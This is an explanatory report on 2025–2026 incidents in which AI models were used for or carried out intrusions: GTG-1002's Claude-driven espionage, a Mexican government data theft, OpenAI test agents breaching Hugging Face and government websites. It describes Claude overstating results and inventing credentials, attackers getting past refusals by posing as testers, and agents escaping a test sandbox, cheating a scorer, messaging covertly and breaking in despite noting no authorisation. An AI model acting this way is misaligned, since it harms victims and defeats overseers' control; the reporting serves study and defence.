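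Anthropic's report also doesn't separate what required a language model from what ordinary software could have done. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had truly accelerated. Anthropic argues in the report that the pace of requests proves Claude was working autonomously. The company's shorter account at first gave that pace as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". No person could type that fast, but a simple script could send requests at that rate. The pace shows that the work was automated but gives little indication of how much of it depended on the model.

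Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, which is a better indication of what the group gained. Klein added that the operation still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic".

### Credentials that did not work

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. According to the report, it claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would say it had got into an internal system when it hadn't.

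The hackers therefore had to check Claude's results before acting on them, which used up some of the time that automation had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It did not say how often Claude was wrong, so it is hard to judge how much the errors slowed them.

Cursor's support bot and Replit's agent made similar errors, but their users had more trouble spotting them. A hacker can try a password to see whether it works, but a customer has no such easy way to check whether a login policy exists. Software can also test passwords, so these errors were unlikely to hinder hackers for long. By 2026, some of the intruders Anthropic investigated were automatically checking their agents' findings.

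### How Anthropic found and stopped the campaign

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. According to the report, the company eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its systems for detecting misuse.

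Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the hackers had passed their access to some victims' networks on to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the attack was ultimately prevented, but the hackers had already breached some organisations before Anthropic banned their accounts.

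### Objections from security researchers

The most common complaint was that outsiders could not check the report. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. Anthropic published none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont concluded that "there's nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which also described suspected Chinese hackers using AI but included indicators.

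Klein replied that Anthropic had privately given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with. This may have protected some likely targets, but it didn't help anyone outside those agreements, and the public had only Anthropic's account to rely on.

Beaumont also objected that the methods were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic likewise reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, but saw this as a reason for concern because other groups could assemble the same setup. Both views are reasonable. If existing defences can detect these tools, a well-defended organisation might have stopped Claude as it would stop a person, but one hacker can now try many more organisations. The report would have been more useful to defenders if it had explained why most of the attempted break-ins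 failed.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in how people see Claude, and its report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But Anthropic also admits in the report that Claude helped to break into government agencies, and it seems unlikely that a company would invent that. LeCun had an interest in the argument too, because Meta released models for free download.

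Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model that often refuses other people's requests. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted him as saying "I continue to refuse to believe" it. His objection became much weaker three months later, when a different company described an attacker's conversations with Claude.

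### The attribution to China

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

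Working hours and holidays are weak evidence, because an intruder can imitate them. The overlaps with earlier groups would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them in a form others can examine. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American product when they could have used a private model. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice them, as a message to Washington. This is speculation, and the hackers may simply have preferred Claude Code because it worked well.

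China rejected the accusation. Asked about it on 14 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, but that such accusations were made without evidence. He added that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

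### Claude and the Mexican government agencies

In late February 2026 the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. Gambit had found material the attacker left exposed online, including long conversations with Claude. Outsiders could therefore study this case more easily than GTG-1002's campaign, for which Anthropic holds the only known record.

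Check Point Research, another security company, says in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) that a single operator compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* instead attributes the attack to a small group. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved.

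Claude resisted at first. When the user asked it to hide traces of the work, it answered that in legitimate testing "you don't need to hide your actions" and that testers have to document them. The user eventually got past these refusals. Anthropic confirmed this, said that Claude still occasionally refused later in the campaign, and banned the accounts.

The recovered material contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that AI carried out, or about five commands per prompt. If each prompt and each command counts as one action, AI performed 83% of them. That is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002, even though this attacker constantly gave Claude new instructions. A high percentage therefore doesn't rule out a person closely directing the work.

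OpenAI's role is disputed. Gambit said the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, and Check Point Research reported that the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen server data and gave the results to Claude. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* also found that the attacker gave OpenAI's models analytical work, so they probably did not refuse everything. They may have refused openly malicious requests but analysed data that looked harmless.

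Some of the supposed victims deny that their systems were breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its findings, so it benefited from the attention. But Anthropic's confirmation and Dragos's work support its main claim that the attacker used Claude.

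The industrial security company Dragos studied the part of the attack aimed at Monterrey's water utility. It examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that Claude recognised a system for managing industrial equipment as a valuable target, although the attacker did not seem to know much about such equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the utility's control systems.

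Anthropic's monitoring exposed GTG-1002, and the other attacker's carelessness exposed the Mexican campaign. The victims' own defences exposed neither. Check Point Research says the same of every operation in its digest, and warns that careful intruders who avoid commercial AI services may go unnoticed.

### More intruders, with less preparation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. The table compares the original campaign with three of the newer ones.

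| Who used Claude | Organisations targeted | Organisations known to be breached |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful |
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | At least 3 |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | At least 14 |

Criminals who steal data and demand payment also used Claude. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

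Much of the preparation has become easier since 2025. Klein described building the software around Claude as the hardest part of GTG-1002's work. Anthropic now says that free, publicly available programs do much of what that software did, and that several newer operations used them.

The cases only partly support CyberScoop's claim that the report shows AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another, and Anthropic links the Russian group to an established espionage operation. The activist is better evidence, because one person broke into more organisations than GTG-1002 did. But the targets were different, and political groups' websites may well be easier to break into than a large technology company.

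Banning accounts is also less effective against some of these intruders. The activist worked for a month using access keys stolen from the systems of Anthropic's customers, so the activity was mixed in with the customers' own. Anthropic says nobody broke into its systems.

The newer report partly addresses Beaumont's criticism by publishing indicators for several of the groups. It also cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in some of the most serious cases. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's test models broke into the company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to attack it.

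### How many breaches involve AI?

These campaigns are not typical of how intruders use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop hacking tools, mostly malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

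Guru and colleagues also found that GTG-1002 had used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of hacking methods, compared with a median of 16. Several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more, so the number of techniques doesn't explain why GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score. They attribute the score to how the group had Claude link the steps of an attack.

The share of accounts the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic can't see hackers who use other companies' models. The study describes the misuse that Anthropic caught and can't show what share of all breaches involve AI. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of the same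 data, so it doesn't independently confirm these findings.

According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, one in four malicious breaches in the 2026 edition of the company's annual report on the cost of data breaches were "AI-enabled". This is an increase of 56% in a year, which implies a share of about 16% the year before. The article, which also advertises IBM's security products, does not explain how IBM collected the data or how breaches were classified as AI-enabled.

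That decision is hard for a victim to make. Check Point Research notes that commands run by AI look much like those of a skilled person, so a company may not know what its intruder used. The label could also cover anything from a fraudulent email polished by a chatbot to a campaign like GTG-1002's. The one-in-four figure may be too high or too low, and the reported increase could partly reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

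IBM also says that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than the average breach. Intruders who use AI may choose larger or richer targets, so the difference doesn't show that AI made the breaches more expensive.

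## OpenAI's test models inside Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and the datasets people use to train and test them. This time no person had chosen the target, and Hugging Face learned whose agents they were only a week later.

AI agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. It suggested that somebody had built the agents on a tool for security research, which was close to the truth. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing new and unreleased models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software, and the models had escaped the isolated test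 environment through flaws in OpenAI's systems.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI published the fullest list of the agents' actions in a technical report on 26 August. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

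Customers were affected much less. According to Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which seemed to hold tasks and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also read some search records. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer's models, datasets or software packages.

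That finding matters more than the number of servers because developers download models from Hugging Face much as they download code from npm. A tampered file could have spread to them as the malicious version of Trivy did.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, says the agents could change Hugging Face's own code, but that a review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI's report says that on 13 July agents altered one private repository and proposed a change to it, which never reached a release. Both accounts can be right if the review covered only what remained in the code afterwards.

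Agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, which may have exposed it to strangers. OpenAI says the agents had encrypted part of the data.

The agents were fairly cautious in other respects. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Forlini (2026) also reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their actions failed.

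Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reported that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, a figure that does not appear in the company's notice.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

A large online service produces far more security alerts than its staff can read. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its alerts and pick out those that deserve attention. According to its notice, this system detected the attack by connecting several signals.

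According to noze, several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems gave them too low a priority, and nobody connected them while the agents were active. The agents first extracted credentials from a server early on Saturday 11 July. They took their last recorded action on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

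Still, Hugging Face's own defences found the intruder. In GTG-1002's espionage campaign and the thefts from Mexican agencies, the victims' defences had not.

To work out what the intruding agents had done, Hugging Face gave the log of more than 17,000 recorded events to its own AI agents. They rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, and few teams could have read such a log by hand in a comparable time. The final count was about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July.

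This analysis also affected the clean-up, because the agents had disguised the data they sent out. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. Stopping at the simple search would have left many stolen credentials working. A few months earlier, an intruder had been able to get back into Trivy because Aqua Security had not fully replaced its credentials.

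### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models that run on their makers' computers. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The work required sending the models large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

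Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards delayed its own investigation. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

But the safeguards exist for a good reason. A log of an attack contains the same commands as a plan for one, and a model can't verify who is asking. If Claude helped everyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in, intruders would claim that too, just as GTG-1002's hackers posed as security testers. Analysis also helps attackers. The hacker in Mexico, for example, used an OpenAI model to examine stolen server data.

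It is also unclear how much harm the refusals did. They affected the reconstruction of the attack, not its detection, and Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. But the company had the staff and computers to set up its own large model during the emergency, which many victims would not have.

Hugging Face suspected on 16 July that its attacker had either tricked a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the case does not show that safeguards restrain only defenders. An ordinary criminal using OpenAI's public products would have met more resistance, but could also have downloaded GLM-5.2.

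Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. The advice is sensible, though it also suits a company whose business is hosting such models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise recommends testing a commercial model on real malicious material in advance.

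In the long term, it may be better to check who the customer is than to guess intentions from the request. OpenAI's "trusted access" programme gives approved defenders more help with security work, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the breach. Such a programme could have prevented the delay only if Hugging Face had already joined a suitable one, and only if its members' accounts were well protected. An intruder with a member's stolen access keys, like those the French-speaking activist used, could get the same help.

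### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen some of the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the breach. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared software service. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance |
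| 27 June | A security tool reported agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Rebuilt the service and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
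| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Credentials collected by the agents matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and made a public statement the next day |

The rebuilding in early July fixed the flaw the agents had used but did not address their behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. On 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, the agents used a different method to set up a new message board.

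In its first public statement, OpenAI gave itself too much credit by saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The internal alert came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. The alert also concerned a separate attack, in which agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the tool meant to detect them.

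OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on the tests involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had since improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so a version running in July might have done worse.

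An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule seems at least as important as the monitoring.

The technical report says some early signs "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have", which fits the table better.

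### The agents' motive

An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and were trying to keep the scorer from detecting the cheating. OpenAI and Hugging Face had at first thought that the agents broke in to steal the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

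The break-in could not have raised any agent's score, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

METR and Redwood's findings are the best outside evidence of the agents' motives, because the investigators read the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. OpenAI supplied the records and asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't determine how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June.

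### Had the models gone "rogue"?

Many reports called the agents "rogue", and people have disagreed about the word ever since. Part of the dispute is whether the breach was a new kind of event. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack, and argued that few people were ready to accept the implications. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and later a "warning shot".

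SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, wrote that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not" and suggested treating OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, pointed out that such disclosures make AI companies look responsible and may encourage regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

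The suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated the attack is now hard to defend, though the company may well have enjoyed showing how capable its models were. Hugging Face had recorded and announced the break-in before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and METR and Redwood later examined the agents' records. OpenAI's admission also exposed it to legal scrutiny, and in August the attorney general of Alabama sent it a subpoena.

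Better evidence supports the view that ordinary security failures were to blame. According to noze, the agents' most important step inside Hugging Face relied on a single stolen credential, which gave administrator access to several internal systems because of a configuration mistake. The attacks on Amazon, Cline and Trivy had also involved credentials that gave too much access. Hugging Face concludes in its timeline that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Even OpenAI says in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

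The agents found several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also shared discoveries so quickly that hundreds of agents could use a new method within hours.

Some agents also mentioned the lack of permission in their written reasoning. Records that OpenAI published in August contradict Forlini's July statement that the models did not know they were hacking. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". A model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour, but these records make it hard to describe the attack as a simple misunderstanding.

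The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they did serious harm nobody had asked for. The word is misleading if readers take it to mean that the agents had turned against OpenAI or wanted to damage Hugging Face, since the records show them trying to pass a test.

The two views also lead to different remedies. If the breach was an ordinary failure, companies need to limit what each credential can do, separate their systems and respond faster to alerts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On that view, developers must also train models to stop when a task can't be done within the rules. OpenAI says it is working on both. Hugging Face can only do the first, because it doesn't control how other companies train their models.

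Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. Hutchins answered that the law applies only to someone who breaks in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's August report answers many questions, but Forlini noticed that it leaves out the instructions the researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had clearly told the agents to stay within the test.

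### What the test shows about released products

An internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale the same month, played a smaller part, and the version in the test lacked several protections that customers' versions have. SANS Internet Storm Center therefore argues that the incident shows the upper limit of what the models can do, not how they normally behave.

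OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. In a separate check, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it examined.

These results suggest that the same breach is much less likely with a released product, but they are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in how they turn out. The risk that remains after a hundredfold reduction also depends on the starting rate. If unprotected agents attacked outside systems in one session out of ten, protected ones would still do so in one out of a thousand. Ordinary customers' requests should lead to fewer attacks than a hacking test, but a popular product handles so many requests that even a very low rate could result in some attacks.

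The test was extreme in other ways. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

Customers rarely set an agent an impossible hacking task, but they often set tasks that can't be finished because a file is missing or a link is broken. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried to break through the restriction on internet access and failed. The attempt shows that the underlying problem also arises in routine office work, not only in security tests. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards in some other training tasks by getting around such obstacles, which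 probably reinforced the habit.

Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and other agents acted without permission on Australian and American government websites.

Whether the models were on sale made no difference to outsiders such as Hugging Face, because the test ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, names the breach as an example of AI escaping human control. However, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require companies to report such events only when they happen outside structured testing, so it might not have required OpenAI to report this one.

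## AI agents on government websites, 2026

About three weeks before OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. Those models were taking a hacking test, but this agent was supposed to be researching medical spending.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion in New York on 24 September 2026. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It holds non-sensitive information such as spending figures, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Albanese said the agent had accessed public and non-public files but, as far as investigators knew, no personal information.

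### What the agent did

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that compiles health statistics. It then got into the Medicare website between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time.

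The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. No customer was using it. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the intrusion happened during either a test or training, though it is unclear which.

OpenAI described the access in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way to get back in.

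Public statements somewhat played down the access. Richard Marles, acting prime minister during Albanese's trip, said that the impact was "relatively minor" and that the data consisted of aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That agrees with OpenAI's email. But Marles also said that the system "has not been in any way compromised", which is hard to defend because an outsider had run instructions on the server and left a file there. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI's public response mentioned aggregate data and file names. The email listed program files and settings, which could be more useful to a later intruder than the aggregate data or file names.

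When Albanese spoke, the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, was helping with a forensic investigation. The government also set up a taskforce to examine whether the intrusion broke Australian law and whether existing laws suit AI agents. The taskforce had apparently not announced a conclusion by the start of December. Government agencies have carried out a rapid review. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

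### What the early headlines got wrong

The agent entered a website for publishing statistics, and Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider breach of Services Australia's network. But some early reports made the intrusion sound like a theft of medical records. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) introduced the story by saying that an agent had hacked Australia's public health insurance. Chee's *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* (2026) said that the agent had breached the "database of Australia's health system".

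Hollingworth's headline also said that three other government systems were "potentially" compromised. Officials were still trying to find out which other systems the agent had affected. Information Age's account of that night names only one other target, the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent failed.

The reported dates differ too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) put the intrusion on 18 July, a month too late. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gave 18 June, which fits the official timeline because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

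### Other government and university websites

On the day of Albanese's announcement, the research lab Transluce published evidence of similar attempts elsewhere. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a service that opens web addresses and checks them for security threats. Agents had used the service to reach pages they could not open directly. In three cases, after ordinary methods of getting data failed, they tried to hack the website that held it.

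A week later the team described two more attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), this time relying partly on the records of a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in the same way. The table lists all five attempts.

| Website | Dates in 2026 | Were they OpenAI's agents? |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |
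| Data USA, a provider of public statistics | 28 May | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Uncertain |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Probably |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |

None of the five attempts appears to have succeeded. But Cable and colleagues warn that their records are incomplete, and they did not identify the Medicare intrusion, which succeeded. Their dates for the Institute of Health and Welfare are also at least a day later than the date Information Age gives for the failed attempt there. One of the dates may be wrong, or agents may have tried more than once.

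The New York Times reported the story the same day. As quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), the newspaper counted at least four new incidents in May and June, presumably Transluce's first three and the Medicare website. It stressed that the agents had been doing relatively mundane data collection, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face.

AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website of school statistics, including one crude hacking attempt. Their searches matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Transluce therefore thinks somebody was grading the agents on whether they found the answer. More than 10,000 requests carried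 a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, but someone else could easily imitate it. The department said it had noticed no effect on its services.

Agents also probed other American government websites, including those of the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Transluce describes this as aggressive use that sometimes broke the sites' rules but fell short of hacking. It found no case in these records where the agents obtained anything that wasn't already public.

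The behaviour may have developed over several months. On 6 March an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, then put a small program in a web address. Weaker signs of similar activity date from November 2025. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned these methods during training, but say their evidence doesn't prove it. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards in training by getting around obstacles, which makes this explanation more plausible.

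Models from companies other than OpenAI probably do this too. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report from October that models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI tried to get past registration and bot checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency website during benchmark tests. The volunteer did not establish that any of them succeeded.

### Rebuilding the Australian incident

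Wang and colleagues, who recreated the Replit deletion, also made an offline version of the Medicare incident. The five models they tested entered the restricted part of the imitation website in 14 of 15 sessions (93%), but in none of the 30 sessions with a control version that lacked the hazard. The 93% rate is far above the same models' harm rates across all the replications, which ranged from 18% to 33%.

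The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few sessions. By the researchers' method, 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. But the difference between the two versions is much too large to be chance.

However, the models in the rebuild got in with a sign-in that the browser had saved, whereas OpenAI's agent exploited a flaw in the server and needed no account or password. Using a saved sign-in is easier and more excusable, since a model could reasonably take it to mean that the user has permission to enter. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these five models would have broken into the real website.

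The rebuild does support a more general explanation, that an agent looking for data will usually enter a restricted area if a way in is available, even without an instruction or an attacker. The five models came from four companies, so the tendency isn't unique to OpenAI's internal agent. That agent's missing safeguards may explain why it was willing to exploit a flaw, but the rebuild can't test this.

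The practical lesson for an agent's owner is to keep its browser signed out of accounts that the task does not need. That would not have protected Services Australia, which had to fix the flaw in its own server. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told Chee that an agent with internet access needs clear limits on which systems it may enter and what it may do when denied access. He said these limits "need to be enforced technically", not left to instructions that the AI has to interpret.

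### Claude's unintended actions

Two weeks after Albanese's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken actions on real websites that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
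- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages for Claude

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

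Outsiders can't easily check that assessment. Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave few details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's own judgement of how much harm its models did. The Philadelphia police are an exception, because they spoke publicly about their case.

### The false murder tip

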